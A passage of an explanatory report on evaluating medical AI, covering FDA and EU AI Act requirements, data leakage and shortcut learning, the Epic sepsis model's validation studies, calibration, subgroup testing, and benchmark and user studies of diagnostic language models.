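Drug companies also use AI to produce evidence for regulators, for example about a drug's safety or the quality of its manufacture. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on this, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. Covington still described it as a draft in August 2026. It sets out seven steps for establishing that a model's output is credible:

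1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's role and scope and what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to establish that its output is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

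The risk in step 3 combines model influence, which is how much weight the model's output has relative to other evidence, with decision consequence, which is how bad a wrong decision would be. Covington considers this similar to the risk grid for generative AI. The FDA gives the example of a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. A model predicts which trial participants are at low risk, and those participants go home after their dose while the others stay under observation. Influence is high because the model's output alone determines who goes home, and consequence is high because a participant could have the reaction with no medical help nearby. In another example, a model checks how full the vials of an injected drug are. A wrong volume could also harm patients, but the model has less influence because the manufacturer independently measures a sample of vials before release.

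A company whose evidence falls short at step 7 does not have to abandon the model. It can collect more evidence or reduce the model's influence by adding another source of evidence or tighter controls. In the trial, for example, a doctor could examine each low-risk participant before sending them home.

Designers of clinical software can do the same. Innolitics describes UpDoc, an LLM-based product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The LLM handles the conversation, while the product's actions follow a fixed protocol under a clinician's supervision. The developer then has to show that the LLM communicates accurately and stays within the protocol, which is easier than showing that it can practise medicine.

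### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI uses into risk categories. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess the device before it goes on sale. Every high-risk system has to meet the same requirements, including transparency under Article 13 and human oversight under Article 14.

Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. This gives a hospital much of the information it needs to grade a use and plan its own tests.

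Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override or disregard an output, and stop the system. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, which follows much of the same reasoning as the FDA's grid. Neither article sets a minimum accuracy, and the ability to override an output does not help clinicians who cannot tell when they should.

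These duties do not yet apply. Amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists individually, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The *National Law Review* reported both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act's list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so some medical software may have to comply by the earlier date.

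### Three uses, graded

No regulator has graded the following three uses together, but the same two considerations apply to all of them.

| | Drafting a visit note | Advising a patient whether chest pain needs emergency care | Ranking drug targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the decision | Low: the doctor edits and signs the draft | High: the patient may act on the advice at once | Low if the team tests many candidates, high if it commits to one |
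| Harm if wrong | Usually limited, occasionally serious | Severe | Wasted money and years of work |
| Who can catch an error | The doctor, if she remembers the visit | Possibly nobody in time | The laboratory team |
| Evidence before use | Drafts compared with recordings, then judged by clinicians | Tests on past emergencies and with actors, then a prospective study | Tests on targets with known results, then experiments |

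An error in a visit note can influence decisions long after the visit, even though the note looks like the safest of the three and many hospitals treat it that way. If a scribe omits an allergy, another doctor may prescribe the drug months later, with no memory of the conversation to check the note against. The grade also rises if the developer adds a feature that suggests diagnoses or orders. The hospital should then write a new intended use and ask for new evidence, even if the supplier calls the feature an update.

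If the chest pain adviser tells someone having a heart attack to stay at home, that person may die. If it sends everyone to hospital, it will never miss a heart attack, but it will fill emergency departments with people who do not need to be there. The FDA would count both as failures, so a test has to include harmless chest pain as well as emergencies.

The severity of the harm also determines how large the test must be. Suppose the developer wants to show that the adviser misses fewer than 1% of emergencies. A system that missed exactly 1% would miss none of 299 emergencies about 5% of the time, because 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. The developer therefore needs about 300 emergencies with no misses to make the claim with 95% confidence, and more if there are any misses. If one in 20 users with chest pain has an emergency, a prospective study would need about 6,000 users to include 300 emergencies. A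 limit of 0.1% would require about 60,000 users. By the same arithmetic, about 60 drafts without a serious error would show that a scribe makes serious errors in fewer than 5% of its notes.

Few developers will run a prospective study of 60,000 people before release. Finding past emergencies in hospital records costs much less, but the records will not show how the adviser questions a frightened patient or whether the patient follows its advice. A developer could instead lower the adviser's influence by having a nurse speak to every patient the adviser would tell to stay home. That would justify a smaller study only if the nurse regularly catches the adviser's mistakes, which the developer would also have to test.

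Research teams have to set their own standard of evidence for AI-ranked drug targets, because the FDA's draft framework for drug submissions excludes drug discovery and the AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. How much evidence a team needs depends on how it uses the ranking. If it tests the top 20 targets in the laboratory, a wrong suggestion wastes one experiment, and the ranking is worth using as long as it finds good targets more often than the team's usual method. If it builds a drug programme around the top target alone, an error may not come to light for years, and by then the company may have turned down better options. The team therefore needs the result confirmed before relying on it for this second use.

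## Testing risk scores and image-reading models

Testers can check a risk score or an image-reading model against what each patient turned out to have. Full testing has four steps. The developer first tests the model on a part of its own data kept cleanly separate from the training data, then on data from other institutions (external validation). The hospital that wants to use the model then tests it on its own past patients (local validation), and finally on live cases with the outputs hidden (a silent trial). Each step can expose failures that the previous one cannot, so a model that has passed only the first may still be useless in clinical use.

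### Splitting the data by patient and by time

A model does unusually well on the cases it was trained on, so the developer has to keep some cases out of training to test it. If anything about the test cases influences training, which is called leakage, the test result partly measures memorization.

Data leakage happens easily with brain scans because each scan consists of many slices, and neighbouring slices from one person look almost the same. If a developer shuffles the slices at random, the same brain ends up in both the training and test data, and the model can score well by recognising the person. Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, reviewed 44 studies of models for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. One of these studies compared splitting the data by slice with splitting it by patient, and accuracy was 94% by slice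 and 66% by patient. Studies that confirmed a split by patient reported accuracies of 66% to 90%, while those at high risk of leakage reported 95% to 99%. These studies also differed in their patients and tasks, so the one that compared both splits is better evidence of the effect of leakage.

Dental X-rays have the same problem because one patient often supplies a series of images. Only four of the 16 publications covered by *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* confirmed that they had kept each patient's images on one side of the split. Leakage can also be subtler. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* explains that developers must use only the training data to choose a model's inputs or fill in missing values. Otherwise, the test patients influence the model even though it never trained on them.

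Splitting the data by date makes the test harder. The developer trains the model on older cases and tests it on newer ones, which shows whether it depends on treatments, equipment or record-keeping that have since changed. A random split hides this dependence because it puts cases from every year into both the training and test sets.

Leakage in the inputs can remain even when data are split by patient and date. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, predicted death in hospital using 422,534 admissions to a Boston medical centre. They trained their models on the earliest 70% of admissions and excluded those patients from the later data. The models used only diagnostic billing codes, yet their AUROCs were 0.97 to 0.98, better than those of published models that also used many other data from the patient record.

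The codes worked so well because hospitals finalise them only after the patient has left or died. Cardiac arrest, brain death and an encounter for palliative care were among the strongest predictors. One model also used superficial injuries to the cornea, perhaps because doctors tend to record such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable. Ramadan and colleagues then examined 100 published prediction studies that used versions of the same public database. Of the 92 that predicted something within a single admission, 37 used that admission's codes, although the database's documentation warns against this.

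No split of the records would expose the problem, because every part contains the codes, as would another hospital's old records. The developer has to specify when the prediction will be made and check when the record system stored each input. A silent trial would also reveal the problem quickly, because patients who are still in the hospital have no final codes.

### When a model recognises the hospital instead of the disease

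A model can also do well on a clean split through shortcut learning, in which it relies on a feature that accompanies the disease in the training data but is not part of the disease.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes an example in a model trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American institutions. About a third of the images from the first institution showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the second. A neural network could tell almost perfectly which institution an image came from. Simply ranking every image from the first institution as more likely to show pneumonia than every image from the second would have given an AUROC of about 0.86. The model's AUROC was about 0.93 on new images from the same two institutions but only about 0.82 at a third.

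Splitting the data by patient could not reveal this shortcut, because the shortcut worked just as well on the test images. At the third institution, recognising the source of an image no longer helped. Some of the drop may have had other causes, such as differences in how the institutions labelled their images.

External validation can miss a shortcut that also works at the second hospital. If both hospitals use portable machines for their sickest patients, a model that recognises images from portable machines will do well at both. Developers therefore also need to check whether the scanner, the site or the patient's age could explain the result. Among the Alzheimer's studies that Young and colleagues reviewed, 79.5% did not control for such confounders and only 15.9% included external validation.

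### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic Systems, whose record software many American hospitals use, released a sepsis risk score that hundreds of hospitals adopted. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the hospital's alert threshold, sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and PPV 12%. Per 1,000 hospitalisations, rounded so that the totals add up, that means:

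| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising an alert for nearly one hospitalised patient in five.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blames the gap on how Epic defined sepsis. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of American public health agencies and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened.

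Epic replied that the hospital's threshold was low and that hospitals have to tune the model before using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases, and changing the threshold cannot improve the model's AUROC of 0.63.

The model may also have used a shortcut, since its inputs included antibiotic orders. An alert triggered by a doctor's antibiotic order gives her no new information. In a 2024 study by another team, the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers used only predictions made before treatment. In a news release quoted by HealthITAnalytics, Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said she suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician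 suspicion" of sepsis.

### Net benefit

Whether an alert with these figures is worth having depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case. Net benefit puts both on one scale:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and n the number of patients. The threshold t is the lowest risk at which a clinician would act. Suppose a nurse would examine any patient with at least a 10% risk of sepsis. She is willing to examine nine patients without sepsis to find one with it, so each false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive.

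For the alert at Michigan, the results are:

- At t = 10%: 0.022 − 0.159 × (0.10/0.90) ≈ +0.004
- At t = 15%: 0.022 − 0.159 × (0.15/0.85) ≈ −0.006

Having no alert gives a net benefit of zero. For a team that would act at a 10% risk, the alert is as good as finding four extra cases per 1,000 hospitalisations with no false alarms, but for a team that would act only at 15%, it is worse than having no alert.

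The break-even point is always the PPV, here 12%. Among patients without an alert, 44 out of 819, or about 5%, have sepsis anyway, so a team willing to act at a risk t below that would do better to examine everyone. The Michigan alert is therefore useful only to people who would act at a risk between 5% and 12%. That range might suit a nurse deciding whether to take another look at a patient, but probably not a doctor considering a treatment with serious side effects.

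Even this calculation overstates the model's benefit, because it counts patients whom doctors were already treating as true positives. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. If only those count as true positives, the net benefit at t = 10% drops to about −0.013, so the alert is worse than no alert at that threshold too.

### Why each hospital needs its own test

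The Epic sepsis model performed poorly at Michigan, but its performance can vary between hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested it in two county emergency departments. It identified 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, with a PPV of 7.6% and a median warning time of zero minutes. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) describes research that found worse performance in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

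Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. It outperformed the original at every site, but the results still varied. The table uses whatever threshold caught 60% of the sepsis cases at each site:

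| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

A hospital cannot assume that another hospital's threshold will work for it. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would get many more false alarms if it used Michigan's threshold of 14. A hospital also cannot work out its PPV from its own sepsis rate and another hospital's sensitivity and specificity. Sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth, but the PPV was higher there than at Michigan because the specificity was much higher.

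Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital. Such cases tend to show up in the emergency department, and the model's AUROC was highest at Emory and MetroHealth, the two health systems with the largest share of them. Michigan and Oregon supplied data from large referral centres, whose patients were more complex.

Local validation also shows which patients the model leaves out. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model's sensitivity was 60% among the rest, so it flagged only about 42% of all cases.

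### Running the model silently

The four health systems tested the new version while clinicians could see its alerts, which may have made it look better than it was. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and those orders count toward the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. They would have preferred to test both versions with the alerts hidden from clinicians, but the hospitals already relied on sepsis alerts.

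In a silent trial, the alerts cannot influence treatment. The trial tests the model on the data available in the record system at the moment of prediction, when some entries may be late or missing, and shows how many alerts staff would get.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently at nine hospitals in and around Boston. They retrained it on patients from early 2023 and tested it on 198,494 encounters from 2024, where its AUROC was 0.89. But 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and most of those patients were easy to rank as low-risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. At the best-balanced threshold for that group, the model would have caught 69% of sepsis cases but flagged 36% of patients, and four out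 of five flags would have been false.

The trial also showed how much a result depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions commonly used by American hospitals or researchers to the same encounters. The number of cases was 2,366, 3,881 or 5,832, depending on the definition, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital comparing two products should therefore check that their developers used the same definition.

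How testers count predictions also matters, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. In a 2026 preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues studied the second version while it ran silently at three other Boston-area hospitals, without local retraining. They first used one score per hospitalisation: the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. This usual method gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one.

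The researchers then repeated the test for every hour of each stay, checking whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse needs to know when an alert appears. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. When they muted further alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, the AUROC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. An early false alert could mute a later true one. Wong and colleagues, using a different method on retrained models, found smaller drops, to between 0.75 and 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. The size of the drop is uncertain, but a hospital planning to mute alerts should test the model with muting switched on.

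Finding out whether the alerts help patients takes a study in which clinicians see them, ideally a randomised trial.

### Calibration plots and recalibration

To check a model's calibration, testers sort patients into groups by predicted risk. For each group, they plot the average predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the share of patients who had the outcome on the vertical axis. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points fall below the diagonal where the model overestimates risk.

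The plot is more informative than a single summary figure. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 from the Epic model does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. After rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, they found an expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed risk) of 0.05. Sepsis occurred in only 2.9% of encounters, so the average error was larger than the average risk. They called the calibration relatively poor.

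A hospital can often correct such errors without retraining the model. Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, list several methods, including Platt scaling, which uses the hospital's own patients to fit two numbers, a and b:

log-odds of corrected risk = a + b × log-odds of original risk

The intercept, a, moves every risk up or down, which helps when the outcome is rarer or more common than in the training data. The slope, b, corrects predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, for example, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 75%, and one of 10% becomes 25%. Isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps instead of a formula. It can correct more complicated errors but needs data from more patients.

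The hospital must check the corrected risks on patients it did not use to fit the correction, or it will introduce leakage again. Platt scaling does not change the AUROC as long as b is positive, so it would not have fixed the original sepsis model's low AUROC at Michigan.

### Testing subgroups

A good overall result can hide poor performance in part of the population. Tuttle and colleagues set the alert threshold at 25 in their test with one score per hospitalisation, as Epic recommends for a first evaluation. The model caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34. It also falsely flagged a third of the older patients, compared with under 1% of the young ones. The AUROC did not reveal the missed cases, because it was higher for the young patients (0.87) than for the older ones (0.75). A lower threshold for young patients would catch more of their cases but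 also cause more false alarms.

Such figures are often imprecise, because sensitivity is measured only in patients who have the condition, and there may be few of them. The study included 7,647 hospitalisations of people under 34, but only 54 involved sepsis. Sensitivity in this group was 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 49%. For the oldest group, with 550 cases, the interval is about 63% to 71%. Halving the width of an interval requires about four times as many cases.

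A wide interval can hide a real difference between groups. Tuttle and colleagues describe performance as similar across racial groups, with a sensitivity of 60% for Black patients and 63% for white patients. But only 77 Black patients had sepsis, so the interval for their sensitivity runs from about 49% to 70%, and the true difference could be more than ten percentage points. Groups defined by several characteristics at once, such as young Black women, are even smaller, and Kelly notes that some may be too small to analyse.

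An interval can also be misleadingly narrow. Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.04 for women admitted to hospital from obstetric care, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.05. The group contained 1,397 encounters but only one case of sepsis. The researchers calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling these encounters, which cannot show how the model would have ranked a different woman with sepsis. A hospital should therefore ask for the number of cases in each subgroup as well as the interval.

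### What the reporting and appraisal guides ask for

Four guides help readers to find these problems in published studies:

| Guide | What it is for | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Reporting studies that develop or test a prediction model | Sources of data, choice of patients, missing data, sample size, discrimination, calibration and fairness |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Judging how far to trust such a study | Possible bias in the patients, inputs, outcome and analysis, and whether the study fits the reader's own use |
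| STARD-AI (2025) | Reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, such as tests of an image reader | How researchers assembled and split the data, how they established the true diagnosis, and how many outputs were right and wrong |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Reporting small, early studies in live care | Who used the system, whether they followed it, and what errors or harms occurred |

A reporting guide such as TRIPOD+AI ensures that readers can see a model's weaknesses, but following it does not make the model good. The studies by Wong and colleagues and by Dutta and colleagues both followed TRIPOD+AI, and both found high rates of false alarms. PROBAST+AI goes further, because readers use it to judge the study. One of its questions is whether every input would be available when the model is meant to be used, which would have caught the models that relied on billing codes.

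Many AI devices on the American market have little published evidence behind them. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), Windecker, Baj and colleagues examined the public records of about 900 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. Only about half of the records reported a study of clinical performance. Of those studies, fewer than one in ten were prospective, fewer than a third gave separate results for men and women, and only about a quarter covered age groups. Developers may hold more evidence than these records contain, so a hospital should ask for it before buying. If there is none, the hospital's local validation may be the first check of how the device performs on patients like theirs.

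## Testing language models that answer in free text

A sepsis score takes a fixed set of inputs and returns one number, which testers can compare with the patient's outcome, whereas an LLM accepts anything a user types. Testers traditionally try software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA doubts this is practical for generative AI, because there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to sample.

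Several answers may also be acceptable. For a patient with a cough and a mild fever, one good doctor might order a chest X-ray and another might ask her to come back in two days. A grader using an answer key with a single correct response would mark one of them wrong.

A model can also give different answers to the same question, as DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) notes, and small changes in wording can change the answer greatly. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, describe two people who gave chatbots very similar descriptions of the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was told to seek emergency care.

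Testers use exam questions, rubrics, simulated consultations and reviews of real cases. Whichever they choose, they should test the finished product, not just the LLM inside it. The law firm WSGR points out that the developer's instructions to the model, the documents it retrieves, its safety filters and the user interface can all change how a device performs.

### Exam questions

The cheapest test is a multiple-choice exam, because a computer can mark it. MedQA, a popular one, uses questions from medical licensing exams. The pass mark is about 60%. An early version of ChatGPT made headlines in 2023 by passing the American licensing exam, and Bean and colleagues describe current LLMs' scores on such exams as nearly perfect.

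Scores this high make the test less useful, a problem known as saturation. If one model gets 97% on 200 questions and another gets 98%, they differ by two questions, and the answers marked wrong for either model may be due to mistakes in the answer key.

High scores can also come from contamination, the LLM equivalent of the data leakage that inflates the results of image readers. Developers train LLMs on enormous collections of text, which may include the exam questions and their answers. If a model has memorised 30% of the questions and can work out 70% of the others, it will score 79% on the exam but would score 70% on new questions.

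According to Innolitics, the FDA's paper lists both problems, along with a lack of representativeness. An exam question gives the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, whereas a patient may leave out the most important symptom. The FDA defines benchmarks as published and reusable, which makes contamination hard to avoid, so it asks whether independent organisations could keep some test data secret.

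### Scoring answers against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth a number of points, that a grader checks against a written answer. Harmful statements lose points. For example, suppose a man writes that he has a sudden, extremely severe headache, and a device gives this answer:

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells him to get emergency care now | +10 | Yes |
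| Asks about other warning signs, such as a stiff neck or confusion | +5 | No |
| Recommends aspirin, which could make a bleed worse | −8 | Yes |

The answer earns 10 − 8 = 2 points. The maximum is 15, because a perfect answer would meet both positive criteria and avoid the negative one. The score is therefore 2 out of 15, or about 13%.

Rubrics work well for varied answers, since two replies can use different words and still meet the same criteria. But the score depends heavily on how many points each criterion is worth. An answer that only asked about warning signs would score 5 out of 15, more than twice as much, even though it never sends the man to hospital. Whoever wrote the rubric made that clinical judgement when choosing the points, so a hospital should read the criteria before relying on the score.

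A rubric also misses any error that its writers did not foresee. An answer that gave a dangerous dose of a drug the rubric doesn't cover would lose no points for it. Long answers have an advantage because they have more chances to meet the positive criteria.

Averaging scores can hide severe errors. If 98 answers get full marks and two meet only the aspirin criterion, the average is still about 97%, so testers should count severe errors separately. Innolitics reports that the FDA would want rubrics based on guidelines or validated by experts, pass marks set in advance, and graders independent of the device company and the LLM's developer.

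### The FDA's ten benchmark elements

The FDA's paper lists ten elements that benchmark tests could cover. Developers would choose among them according to the device's intended use and risk.

| Element | Examples of what testers would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety-critical recognition and escalation | Whether the device recognises an emergency and responds in time |
| Scope maintenance and boundary adherence | Whether users can push it beyond its intended use, and whether it refuses too much |
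| Calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral | Whether it sounds confident when the evidence is contested or out of date |
| Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Current guidelines, drug interactions and patients with special needs |
| Information gathering and analysis | Follow-up questions, and settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Quantitative and measurement analysis | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values |
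| Communication and comprehension | Plain language, empathy and pressure on the user |
| Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rewording and long conversations |
| Subgroup performance | Results by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Agentic competencies, for devices that carry out tasks | Recognising failed tools and stopping for human approval before an irreversible step |

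An exam mostly covers the fourth element. Testing escalation, for example, requires a conversation that changes as it goes on. A tester might begin with mild indigestion, mention sweating two messages later and then pain spreading down the left arm, and count the messages before the device recommends emergency care. She might also insist that the cause is stress, to see whether the device agrees and reassures her. The test should also include harmless cases, as it did for the chest pain adviser.

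A tester can check how a device handles uncertainty by asking about a treatment on which guidelines disagree, or by asking for a dose without giving the patient's kidney function. A good answer states what is missing or disputed and, where necessary, refers the user to a clinician. The FDA would treat false confidence as a safety failure. This is reasonable because users respond to tone. One participant in Bean and colleagues' study justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

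Repeatability matters because two devices with the same average can fail in very different ways. Suppose two devices are each right 90% of the time, but one always fails on the same tenth of cases, while the other has a one-in-ten chance of failing each time, whatever the case. If testers run each case once, the two look identical. If they run each case ten times, the first device is right every time on 90% of cases, but the second on only about 35% (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A developer can find and block the questions that the first device gets wrong, but the second may fail on any question, including one it answered correctly a minute earlier. Testers should also reword the questions and change the order of the facts, because real users will not phrase questions as they appear in the test.

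### Simulated consultations and Microsoft's MAI-DxO

A doctor starts with very little information and has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft built a simulation of this process to test its diagnostic system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), and published the results in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes the basic design, which works like this:

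1. The system receives a short description of the patient.
2. An LLM plays several doctors, who suggest diagnoses and debate what to do next.
3. The system asks a question or orders a test.
4. A second AI model, the gatekeeper, looks up the answer in the full case record and reveals only what the system asked for.
5. The system repeats these steps until it commits to a diagnosis.

The researchers then compared the diagnosis with the one on record and added up the estimated cost of the tests. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the accuracy:

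| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency patients admitted to hospital | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The estimated cost of the system's tests was between a third and half that of the tests the physicians chose.

The gap is very large, but the comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. They could use reference materials but worked alone, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that specialists or medical teams usually handle such cases. The figures therefore do not show that the system would outperform a hospital.

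Most of the accuracy also came from the underlying LLM. UA.News reports that GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9% of the complex cases right at an estimated cost of $8,400 each. Adding the orchestrator raised accuracy by only about four percentage points, though it saved about $3,000 per case. It did not significantly improve accuracy or cost on the emergency cases. It helped a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, much more, raising its accuracy from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

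Contamination is a concern for the journal cases, because they may have been in the LLMs' training data. The emergency cases provide a partial check. The doctors did about 11 points better on them than on the journal cases, while MAI-DxO did about three points worse. One would expect this if memorization had helped MAI-DxO with the journal cases, but it does not prove it, because the two sets differ in other ways. Memorization is unlikely to explain MAI-DxO's whole lead over the doctors, which was still more than 30 points on the emergency cases.

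According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, or 18%. If the unreviewed cases contained errors at the same rate, a system that was always right would score only about 82% on them. The test included only patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and left out those who went straight to intensive care. All the patients had been admitted, so the test could not show whether the system would order unnecessary tests for people well enough to go home.

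The study's largest omission is real patients. The gatekeeper's answers come from a record that doctors have already put together, whereas a real patient may misunderstand a question or forget when the pain began. If the record doesn't contain an answer, the gatekeeper may generate a false one, and nobody can check it against the patient. The study also tested only the diagnosis, not whether the treatment that followed would have been safe. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which consenting patients will talk to the system alongside their normal care.

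### What happens when members of the public use the model

Bean and colleagues had already tested LLMs other than MAI-DxO with people acting as patients. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine having the symptoms described in written scenarios. Participants had to name the conditions they might have and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

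The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models.

| | LLMs alone, on average | People using the LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
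| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People using an LLM did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they did worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one.

The models named a relevant condition in 91% to 99% of cases when working alone, but the transcripts show that they did so in only 66% to 73% when talking with people. One reason is that people left out information. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those.

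Participants also had trouble picking out the right suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly higher.

Testing the models with exam questions or simulated users would not have predicted this result. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. When the researchers replaced the participants with LLMs acting as patients, the simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much better than the real people. They were also unnaturally consistent, choosing the right course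 of action in either all ten trials or none for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

The three models are now old, and the researchers expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks, but it is less clear whether that would help users. The models tested already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had all the facts, so more medical knowledge could not have added much. A model that asked better follow-up questions and gave one clear recommendation might help more. The participants were not ill or frightened, and the scenarios covered mostly common conditions, so results for real patients could be better or worse.

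Bean and colleagues' results are compatible with Microsoft's. MAI-DxO chose its own questions, got a full answer to each and made the diagnosis itself, so there was no user to leave out a symptom or overlook the right suggestion. Microsoft's design measures how well a system can investigate a case when information is available on request. Bean and colleagues' design is more informative for a chatbot that the public will use, because it tests the user and the device together and compares them with what people would do without the device. The FDA is considering both of these ideas for its own approach, according to WSGR.

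### Reviewing real cases

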